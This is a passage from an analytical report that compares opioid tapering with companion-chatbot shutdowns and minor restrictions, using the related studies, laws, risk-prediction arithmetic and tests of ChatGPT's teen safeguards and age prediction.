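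The two policies also cause different losses. A new patient who can't have opioids loses a possible benefit that, on average, other drugs provide equally well. The woman would lose a treatment she has built a job around. Even if the drug helps her less than she believes, stopping it would not return her to the condition she was in before she started. A doctor can therefore refuse to start a new patient on 120 MME while continuing to prescribe it to her, without being inconsistent. She and her doctor could still try a small reduction, pause if she does badly, and reverse it if necessary.

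A limit on new prescriptions still has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues found that after guidelines for chronic pain took effect, prescribing also fell for people with cancer or acute pain. Patients with no physiotherapist or pain clinic nearby would also lose more from such a limit than the SPACE trial suggests.

It can also be hard to tell who is new to opioids. If the woman's doctor retires, she becomes a new patient at the next clinic and perhaps at the next pharmacy, so a rule for new prescriptions would cut her dose too. Kertesz and colleagues note that other doctors may be unwilling to take on such patients. A limit meant for people who have never taken opioids therefore has to depend on the patient's history rather than on how long the current doctor has known them, and has to let another doctor continue an existing dose.

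Tapering might still save lives over a longer period. Krebs and colleagues point out that a lower dose would prevent deaths gradually, while withdrawal and distress would cause deaths early, so a one-year study could miss the benefit. Fenton and colleagues found no benefit after two years, but nobody has followed large numbers of tapered patients for ten years. In June 2024 the National Academies committee counted 14 randomized trials in progress that bear on tapering. Most are too small to measure deaths, though researchers may be able to combine their results. The trials will provide little evidence about forced tapering, because only patients willing to have their dose reduced are likely to join.

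## Bans and removals of companion chatbots

Several companies have taken a companion chatbot away from all its users on the same day, whereas a doctor who tapers a patient's opioids changes only that patient's dose. Researchers have begun to study how users reacted, and US lawmakers are deciding how much access minors should have to companion chatbots.

### Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI

In February 2023, amid pressure from regulators, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app without warning. Users kept their companions but lost a form of intimacy many had come to expect. According to research by De Freitas and others, summarized in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), users felt that their companion had become someone else, some mourned it, and users' mental health got worse.

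In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model many people had been talking to in ChatGPT. This was a product upgrade, not a safety measure. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers but later retired it.

In late October 2025, after reports of teenagers who had become suicidal following long use, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It capped their chats at two hours a day, then gradually lowered the cap and ended access on November 25. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the company also gave young users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of the child-safety group Common Sense Media told KQED that the time limits were better than an abrupt cutoff, but that a slower reduction would have been safer. He also wanted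 the company to put distressed children in touch with clinicians.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Do and colleagues found 30 other cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company's decision had interrupted its users' relationships with an AI. The cases involved 16 companion systems and three general assistants. Safety or compliance with rules, including app store rules, was the most common reason and played a part in 15 cases. Commercial reasons played a part in 11 and product development in five.

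| What the company changed | Cases | Cases that removed or restricted a relationship feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the service, character or model | 11 | 11 | The companion app Soulmate shut down |
| Limited the amount of chat or stored history | 7 | 4 | Chai showed users only the last 14 days of chat |
| Limited what users could talk about | 5 | 5 | Character.AI restricted romance for teenagers |
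| Replaced the model behind a companion | 4 | 1 | Character.AI users found their characters repetitive |
| Closed one way of reaching the service | 2 | 0 | SpicyChat disappeared from iPhones but not the web |
| Removed a feature | 1 | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

The third column shows what Do and colleagues call relational discontinuity, the loss of something that users relied on to keep the relationship going. They recorded three other risk factors. Nine cases directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children or people with a health condition. In 20 cases the company did not give adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to save conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or mental health support. Soulmate's users, for instance, had about a week's notice but no such help.

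### A model of distress on Reddit

Do and colleagues could identify a start date and find enough Reddit discussion for 19 of the 30 events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the affected platforms, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software labeled each post according to whether its language resembled anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thinking, and the researchers calculated the daily share of posts with each label. They measured grief separately by scoring how positive and how emotionally intense the grief-related words were.

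A simple comparison of before and after could mislead. Distress might already have been rising, or a holiday or some bad news might have upset people everywhere. The researchers therefore used an interrupted time-series model, which estimates what would have happened without the event and measures the departure from it:

expected level = usual level + earlier trend + outside influences + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards

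The first three terms describe the forum as it would have been without the event. The model estimates outside influences using three Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The jump is the sudden change on the day of the event, and the last term allows the effect to grow or fade over the following two weeks.

Separate estimates for each of the 19 events would be very noisy, so the model analyzes the events together. It pulls each event's estimate toward what is typical for events with the same risk factors, because such events are assumed to tend to have similar effects. It also estimates how much the jump differs between events with and without each risk factor.

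The table gives the immediate changes in the odds that a post showed each kind of distress, with 95% intervals for the average event. A dash marks an estimate the researchers did not keep. They kept the largest set of estimates in which they expected no more than 5% to point in the wrong direction, so an estimate could qualify even if its interval included zero.

| Kind of distress | Change at an average event | Difference if a relationship feature was lost | Difference if there was no transition support |
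|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% (−1.2% to +25.3%) | +45.6% | – |
| Anxiety | +10.1% (+0.3% to +20.6%) | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% (+0.2% to +11.9%) | +12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

These are changes in odds, and the absolute changes may be small. If 2% of a forum's posts normally contained suicidal language, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%. The interval for this estimate includes zero, so the average event may not have raised suicidal expression.

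The loss of a relationship feature has a clearer link with suicidal expression, at 45.6% with an interval from 10% to 91%. But that figure compares events that removed a relationship feature with events that didn't, so it can't simply be added to the 11.5%. If the 19 events had the same mix as the full 30, the odds of suicidal expression would have risen by about 23% when a relationship feature was lost and fallen by about 15% when it wasn't. The fall probably occurred because users flooded the forums with technical complaints, which lowered the share of every other kind of post. It is hard to believe that a worse model or a missing iPhone app made anyone less suicidal.

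Loneliness jumped more after events without transition support, but the difference then shrank by 3.8% a day, which would close the gap in about ten days. The researchers found no such decline for suicidal expression. Lack of notice was not clearly linked to the immediate jump in any outcome, but depression afterwards rose by 1.4% a day relative to events with adequate notice. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached users.

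The study did not find clearly larger effects for events that affected vulnerable groups. This is only weak evidence that vulnerable users cope as well as others, because the study classified events rather than individual users as vulnerable. The lonely adults who lost GPT-4o therefore counted as general users. When Character.AI barred minors, adults who could still chat kept posting in the same forums, which would have diluted any reaction from the minors.

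### What the posts can't show

The posts show changes in a forum as a whole rather than in individual people. If suicidal expression rises after a shutdown, existing members may feel worse, or people who were already suicidal may have started posting more. The data would miss people who took the loss badly and stopped using Reddit, as well as people who deleted the app with relief and never wrote about it. The study has no records of suicide attempts or deaths, and most users of these products never post on Reddit.

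The software may also mistake grief for a more serious problem, such as suicidal thinking. Its developers trained it on forums that included one for suicidal people, and it was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests. But users often describe losing a companion as a death, and their posts could share a lot of vocabulary with posts by people who want to die. One odd result also calls for caution about the language measures in general. When users lost a relationship feature, grief-related words became more intense but also more positive, perhaps because people were writing affectionate farewells.

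Do and colleagues counted a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction, which could exaggerate the average effect. They also used a single start date, which could hide part of an effect. Character.AI announced its ban about four weeks before completing it, so if the start date was the day access ended, any distress at the announcement would fall in the "before" period.

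Two weeks is also too short to judge a ban. A teenager might be miserable for ten days but better off six months later. The study measures some of the harm caused by removing a companion, but none of the harm that removing it might prevent.

### Laws and bills on chatbots for minors

California has restricted chatbots rather than banning them. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Raine had received advice from ChatGPT before his death. OpenAI supported the law, which was one of 13 on children's online safety that Newsom signed that day.

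The main rules take effect on July 1, 2027. The law's text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18:

- One continuous session can last at most an hour.
- A child can spend at most two hours a day on one company's companion chatbots.
- The chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones, although the rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds.
- The app sends no push notifications.

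Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can also block access for a child under 16. Because the daily limit applies to each company separately, a child who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A lonely 15-year-old will therefore still have a chatbot to talk to, but it will act much less like a companion. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent through a linked account, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

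Companies have to get users' ages from a signal that the phone or app store provides, or treat everyone as a child. If the 30-year-old man who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night used a service that did not check ages, he would have to split his conversation into two sessions. The chatbot would also stop using what he had told it before, at least until the company knew he was an adult.

New York has gone further in some respects. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companies from offering minors 12 categories of chatbot features. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), these include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, and violations can cost up to $25,000. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the law also covers users whose age a company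 hasn't checked and isn't limited to products sold as companions. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither state has banned companion chatbots for minors outright. California's legislature passed AB 1064 in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) described the bill as a prohibition on companion chatbots.

The main proposal for a ban in Congress is the GUARD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley. It would bar minors from using AI companions, require all chatbots to verify users' ages, and make it a crime for companies to let chatbots solicit sexual content or self-harm from minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's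 office.

Other federal bills rely on safeguards. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. It emphasizes child safety, privacy and the role of parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House passed a package on children's online safety that month. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

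### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that the worst harm is so severe that even a small risk of it is too much for a child. They point to Raine and to the 14-year-old from Florida whose mother sued Character.AI. Opponents can reply that a few cases don't show how often chatbots cause such deaths. Common Sense Media's polling found that nearly three in four teenagers had used an AI chatbot, so many teenagers who die by suicide will have used one, whether or not it contributed to their deaths. This is a good reason not to blame chatbots for every such death, but it is a weaker answer to Raine's case, where the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote to him.

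A second argument for a ban is that nobody should rely on companies' safeguards. Common Sense Media holds that AI companions "are not safe for kids under 18". A ban would protect a child even if the chatbot failed to recognize a crisis, whereas a rule about how chatbots respond works only if they follow it. California's law requires better safeguards and checks on them, but it gives companies until 2029 for the first independent audit and exempts those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032. Someone who would accept well-tested companions could reasonably support a ban until the tests exist.

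Minors are also less able than adults to consent to the risks. An adult can decide that comfort now is worth some dependence later, but a 13-year-old may not understand what dependence would be like. California lets parents decide, which works only if they pay attention, and Torney says many parents don't know that their children use chatbots. The consent argument for a ban is weaker for 17-year-olds, who will be free to use the same products within a year.

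### The case against a ban

The main objection to a ban, made by Gill, is that it takes support away from the young people who most need it. KQED reports that a third of teenagers in Common Sense Media's polling preferred talking to a chatbot over talking to a person. Supporters of a ban can answer that this preference is part of the problem, and that trials have mostly found brief relief from loneliness and no lasting improvement. But those trials studied adults and university students, so they are weak evidence of how chatbots affect an isolated 15-year-old. A ban based on age alone also treats a teenager who has friends and a school counselor the same as one who has neither.

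Bans may also push users toward less safe services. When Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users in a study by Banks tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Teenagers shut out of a large service could move to a small one with weaker safeguards, and California's exemption means small services will face the least scrutiny. A law that covers every company would make switching harder than one company's ban does, and some teenagers wouldn't look for an alternative. Whether a ban reduces harm overall depends on how many users switch and how much worse the alternatives are. Neither can be estimated from the Soulmate study, because its users were losing an entire service and had strong reasons to look for another.

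A ban for minors also affects adults, because a company can't exclude children without checking users' ages. Medill (2026) reports that the GUARD Act's age checks would apply to all chatbots. An adult who wants to ask a chatbot about depression might have to prove their age first, and might decide not to ask. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups find the bill's language too broad. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) describes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas that legislators have copied from social media regulation. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

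Age checks need not reveal who someone is. California's age signal gives only an age bracket. New York requires companies to offer a method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These rules address much of the privacy objection, but any check will wrongly block some adults and let some children through. Limits on minors' use also need age checks, so objections to the checks apply to California's law as well as to a ban. Mistaking an adult for a child does less harm under California's law, because the adult can still use the chatbot for two hours a day.

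### Sudden loss for existing users

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed Character.AI's ban but warned that the weeks after it could be dangerous. She told KQED that children might feel "like their best friend just died", and that some suicidal behavior had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot. Her warning resembles the main lesson of opioid tapering, that withdrawing something a person relies on carries risks that never starting it does not. Speed and support plausibly matter in both cases. However, a teenager who returns to a chatbot faces nothing like the overdose risk of a patient who returns to an old dose. A doctor can also pause a taper when a patient is doing badly, whereas Character.AI set one deadline for every minor. The evidence on chatbots is much weaker than that on opioid tapering, since it comes from forum posts and small studies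 of people who lost a companion.

California's law makes no special provision for children who already use chatbots heavily. On July 1, 2027, a 15-year-old who talks to one for four hours a day will have to stop after two, unless a parent changes the setting. Legislators could instead have applied the limit to new accounts immediately and phased it in for existing ones. When a company can't avoid such a change, Do and colleagues recommend temporary access to the old version and a way to save conversations. However, a slower reduction would let the heaviest users keep using the product for longest, and it may be harming some of them.

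## Restricting only those predicted to be harmed

Adaptive treatment, unlike a ban, depends on learning about each person. It is a loop of gathering signals, estimating the risk, choosing a response, watching the result, and revising. Suppose the woman with back pain tells her doctor that she is sleeping badly and has run out of tablets early. The doctor judges that an overdose has become more likely and lowers the dose by a tenth. A month later she can no longer manage her job, so the doctor restores the old dose and tries something else.

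Software can follow the same loop. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety layer for AI agents that uses a person's chat history to build a profile of their health, psychological stability and current mood, with a confidence score for each entry. It combines the profile with the latest request into a risk score from 0 to 100 and picks one of four responses: allow the request, allow it with safeguards, refuse but offer an alternative, or refuse outright. It also keeps a record of recent violations, which makes later decisions more cautious. The system might allow advice to take an ordinary painkiller for a headache if the user is a healthy adult, but not if they take anticoagulants. The tests used fictional users, most of them written by GPT-4o, so they can't show whether real people would be better off.

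Most tools now in use, such as the HAS-BLED bleeding score, estimate how likely a person is to be harmed, but not whether the product would cause that harm. Larochelle and colleagues linked opioid tapering to more overdoses and suicidal events in the high-dose patients who were already at most risk. A tool that correctly identified those patients and then cut their doses could therefore have increased the harm.

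### How good a test has to be

In the invented trial, the product raises the chance of doing well from 50% to 75% for half of the high-need users (A) and lowers it from 50% to 35% for the other half (B). Suppose a test correctly restricts a share *s* of B and wrongly restricts a share *f* of A. Then

share of high-need users who do well = 0.55 + 0.075*s* − 0.125*f*

The 0.55 is the result under open access. Losing access makes people in B better off by 0.15 on average, and B makes up half of the users, which gives 0.075. It makes each person in A worse off by 0.25, which gives 0.125.

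The test beats open access only if *s*/*f* is greater than 5/3, because a wrongly restricted person loses more than a correctly restricted person gains. Any test better than chance beats a ban, because the product helps high-need users on average and the test leaves some of them with access. If the product harmed high-need users on average, any test better than chance would beat open access, and a ban would be harder to beat.

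A test that catches 80% of B and wrongly restricts 30% of A brings the share who do well to 57.25%. This assumes that people who lose access end up no worse than people who never had it. The evidence on opioid tapering suggests otherwise, and so, more weakly, does the evidence on chatbot shutdowns. If being cut off itself lowers each restricted person's chance of doing well by 10 percentage points, the same test does worse than leaving everyone alone:

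| Policy | Share doing well, no cost of being cut off | Share doing well, cost of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 50% | 40% |
| Open access | 55% | 55% |
| Test with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 | 57.25% | 51.75% |
| Perfect test | 62.5% | 57.5% |

The first column of results applies to new users and the second to people who already rely on the product. With the added loss, a correctly restricted person gains only 0.05 and a wrongly restricted one loses 0.35, so *s*/*f* would have to exceed 7, which few tests of human behavior achieve.

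A doctor or company can use the same numbers to decide how sure to be before restricting one person. Restriction is worthwhile for a new user if the chance that they belong to B is above 62.5%, and for an existing user if it is above 87.5%. A policy that uses one cut-off for both will restrict too few new users or too many existing ones.

A milder response requires much less certainty. A safeguard that prevents half of B's loss and reduces A's gain by a tenth would be worth using on anyone with more than a 25% chance of belonging to B. Half of all high-need users belong to B, so the best policy without a test would be to give everyone the safeguard, and 57.5% would then do well. That is slightly better than the result of using the imperfect test to cut people off, even if being cut off does them no harm.

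### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suicide risk is much rarer than membership of B, and rarity makes false alarms a bigger problem. OpenAI's latest published estimate is from October 2025. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. Suppose that exactly these people are in danger, and that a test flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

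| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the people the test flags are in danger. If the test cleared 99.9% of the people who are not in danger, that share would rise to 57%.

The 0.15% is uncertain because it relies on software to find these conversations, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users would produce more than six false cases for every real one. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot. The figure is also based on what people write, which is an imperfect guide to danger. If only a tenth of the people who show these signs were in danger, roughly 1% of the people the test flagged would be in danger.

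A flag can still be useful when only 12% of the people it identifies are in danger, because that is about 80 times the rate among average users. Showing a crisis line to eight flagged people to reach the one in danger burdens the other seven very little. Locking eight accounts or sending police to eight homes to reach that person is much harder to defend.

Human reviewers could remove false alarms, but they would have a very large number of cases to check. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At that scale, the hypothetical test would flag about 11 million people a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to read.

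### Opioid risk scores

Doctors have tried for decades to predict who will misuse opioids. The Opioid Risk Tool, which Webster and Webster published in 2005, adds up points for a family or personal history of addiction, for being aged 16 to 45, and for mental illness. A score of eight meant high risk, and the original version gave three points to a woman who had been sexually abused as a child but none to a man with the same history. A later version dropped the question. In 2019 Klimas and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such tools and found none that was particularly useful for identifying patients at low risk.

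NarxCare, a commercial product from Bamboo Health, uses prescription records instead of a questionnaire. US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and NarxCare turns a patient's entries into scores from 0 to 999. More prescribers, more pharmacies, larger amounts and overlapping prescriptions all raise the scores. A doctor or pharmacist sees the result within seconds. Bamboo Health tells them not to base a decision on the scores alone.

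The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* in 2021 that a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, lost her doctor because of a high score. The woman later worked out that her dogs' prescriptions for opioids and sedatives had raised the score because they were under her name. Szalavitz also cites research in which a fifth of the patients most likely to look like "doctor shoppers", people who collect drugs from several doctors, had cancer. Cancer patients often see several specialists. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, argued in 2022 that regulators should treat such scores as medical devices, since the company keeps its formula secret and independent researchers have hardly tested it.

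These criticisms don't prove that the scores do more harm than good overall. A pharmacist who notices that a patient is taking opioids and sedatives prescribed by two doctors who don't know about each other may prevent a death. But nobody has run a trial comparing patient outcomes with and without the scores.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs tested its own tool, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), which uses medical records to predict which patients on opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event. A high score doesn't trigger a dose cut, but leads a team from different specialties to review the patient's case and consider measures such as naloxone, closer follow-up or addiction treatment.

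In 2018 the department required reviews for patients whose scores were in the top 1%. It then widened the requirement to the top 5%, on dates assigned to hospitals at random. This let Strombotne and colleagues (2022) compare similar patients at hospitals that had the wider rule and hospitals that did not have it yet. The trial covered 140 facilities and 44,042 high-risk patients. Patients under the rule had about five times the odds of getting a review, and their odds of dying within four months were 22% lower (95% interval 6% to 35%).

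This is the best evidence that acting on a prediction can help people who take opioids, but it is unclear why deaths fell, because the trial found no detectable effect on overdoses, suicide attempts or the other serious events it tracked. The reviews may have brought patients more medical attention of every kind, or the fall in deaths may be partly luck. The trial tested the reviews rather than the accuracy of the scores, so reviewing patients chosen at random might have helped too, although it would probably have found fewer urgent problems.

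### Blood tests for clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs have failed. In a 1988 trial of 268 such patients by Kane and colleagues, 30% responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on an older drug. Clozapine also lowers the risk of suicidal behavior. But in a small share of patients it destroys nearly all neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and an ordinary infection can then be fatal. Several patients in Finland died this way in 1975, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in many countries.

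The United States approved clozapine in 1989 on the condition that patients have regular blood tests. Under a later schedule, patients were tested every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that. Pharmacists could not dispense the drug without a recent result, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". If a patient's white blood cell count fell too far, the doctor stopped the treatment, usually before an infection developed.

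The tests worked well as a safeguard. Honigfeld and colleagues reported in 1998 that 382 of the first 99,502 patients in the US registry had developed the severe form of the condition and 12 had died. They would have expected up to 149 deaths at the rates seen before monitoring. A blanket restriction would have prevented the 12 deaths, but it would have denied the drug to the other 99,490 patients.

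Clozapine had two advantages over opioids and chatbots: a blood count detects the harm as it begins, so doctors don't have to predict who will suffer it, and the harm usually reverses if they act in time. No comparable measurement exists for a person slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

Yet the monitoring also kept people from treatment. Weekly blood tests are hard for someone who is severely ill, lives far from a laboratory or fears needles, and the registry gave doctors a reason to choose other drugs. Perhaps three in ten people with schizophrenia don't respond to standard drugs, but only about one in 20 American patients was taking clozapine. Clozapine's other serious side effects and many doctors' limited experience with it also contribute to this low use.

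Regulators were slow to revise the rules. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent naturally have fewer neutrophils without getting more infections, but until 2015 the US rules had no separate threshold for them, and some had to stop taking a drug that was not harming them. The risk of severe neutrophil loss is highest in the first months and then falls steeply, yet patients had to have monthly tests for as long as they took the drug. In November 2024, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 14 to 1 that the registry and its requirements were no longer needed for safe use. The FDA stopped enforcing the registry program in February 2025 and formally ended it that June. It still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacists can now dispense the drug without a result.

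### Age prediction and alerts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person discusses. If the model predicts that an account probably belongs to a minor, OpenAI moves the account to a version with more safeguards. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age to a company called Persona with a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document.

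Age prediction is only partly adaptive. The system assesses each person separately, but it predicts only age, and everyone it places under 18 gets the same basic safeguards. The 30-year-old man who talks to a chatbot every night would see no change if the system judged his age correctly, however dependent he became.

Other safeguards respond to what people write. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets an answer, though people attached to one model may notice the change. It is harder to decide what a good answer looks like. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies to people in distress agreed with one another only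 71% to 77% of the time. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, simulated over 50,000 conversations and found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with more ambiguous signals, such as stories and role-play about suicide.

Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can be alerted in certain high-risk situations. Adults can name a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, when software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and if they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with few details. The review should remove many false alarms. But the feature needs a friend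 or relative who has agreed to the role, so it offers least to people like the man of 30, who has nobody else to confide in.

### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and study tools that switches on for users who are, or seem to be, aged 13 to 17. It reduces sensitive content, suggests breaks and adds parental alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI also said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

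The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, and more often than before encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

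Its responses to a crisis got worse in other ways. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports how ChatGPT replied to prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, and the share that referred the user to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made, by the Youth AI Safety Institute's overall count, which must define a referral more broadly than naming a hotline.

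Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but these conversations triggered no parental alerts. The testers received only four alerts in total, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. If alerts do depend on a long history, that would reduce false alarms, because a single dark remark is weaker evidence of danger than a month of them. But the system would also miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night they are in danger.

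Age prediction failed the same test. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts, which hinted at a younger user by mentioning things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually the testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

OpenAI disputes the findings. A spokesperson told Reuters that parent and teen accounts can take hours to link and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier would settle the dispute.

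OpenAI says its system for judging age deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A one-week test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have switched. Users get some extra protection in the meantime, and a single statement can mislead, since an adult may be writing a story or quoting a child. Still, two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in crisis. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* had praised OpenAI's commitment to use the safeguards for minors whenever it is unsure of someone's age, and the delay seems hard to reconcile with that commitment.

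OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger dataset shows more hotline information appearing to users under 18 during the test period. Both claims could be true, because the number of hotline messages can rise when more teenagers raise the subject, even if each teenager who needs hotline information is less likely to get it. To compare the claims, OpenAI would have to publish how often users received hotline information in conversations that called for it.

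Neither party is neutral, since OpenAI is defending its product and Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules. But Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI, as KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reports, so its funding gives it no obvious reason to be harsh. Its before-and-after design is a strength, because the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts produced fewer referrals after the launch. However, those prompts came from adult testers, and teenagers may write differently.

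According to OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published the same day, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% talk to it for over three hours without a break. The average is a poor guide to that small group's use, and the group may include many of the highest-need users. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. Many of those conversations would have ended about then anyway, so OpenAI would need a comparison group without reminders to show that reminders work.

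### Privacy and concealment

Better predictions require more information about people. Detecting growing dependence would require tracking a person's mood, sleep and friendships over months, and the profile would be damaging if it leaked or if an insurer or a court obtained it. Even correct age predictions can reduce privacy. To stop OpenAI from continuing to estimate their age, adults can verify it by giving Persona a selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

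Companies can limit what they pass on about a user. Parents with linked accounts can't read their child's conversations, and trusted contacts get only a short notice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gave privacy as the reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, although reviewers look at conversations in which someone plans to hurt others.

The loop also depends on people being honest. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She died by suicide. Her case supports alerts, since the chatbot had information that might have allowed someone to help her. But it also suggests a danger in them, because people who hide their thoughts from a therapist may also hide them from a chatbot once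 they learn that it can tell someone or that they could lose access to it.

Among the invented high-need users, the test with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 beats open access if nobody hides anything and being cut off does no harm. If half of the people in B whom it would have caught learn to avoid the words that trigger it, *s* falls to 0.4 and the share doing well falls to 54.25%, just below open access. If people in A hide just as often, *f* halves too and the test keeps a small advantage, at 56.1%. So the test does worst when the people in most danger have the strongest reason to hide. Those who hide may also lose the one place where they could speak openly, which the calculation leaves out.

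A patient who takes extra tablets on bad days faces the same choice about whether to tell her doctor. If she is likely to lose the prescription by admitting it, she has a reason to lie, and if she lies, the doctor can't warn her about the risk or make sure she has naloxone. Clozapine patients can't hide a low neutrophil count from a blood test, but they can stop turning up for tests. People have less reason to hide when the response adds help, as the reviews under STORM do, than when it takes something away.

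### When the signals change

A test that works today can fail later because people change. Teenagers keep different hours in the summer holidays than in term time, which could cause errors in a model that uses their hours of activity. Users invent new slang for suicide, and some learn it to get past a filter. OpenAI says that it keeps refining its age model and that its estimates of distress may not be comparable from one year to the next. An apparent rise in distress could reflect a change in the users or in the detector. Product changes can also affect how safeguards perform, as the fall in hotline referrals after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens suggests, so safeguards need retesting after each major update.

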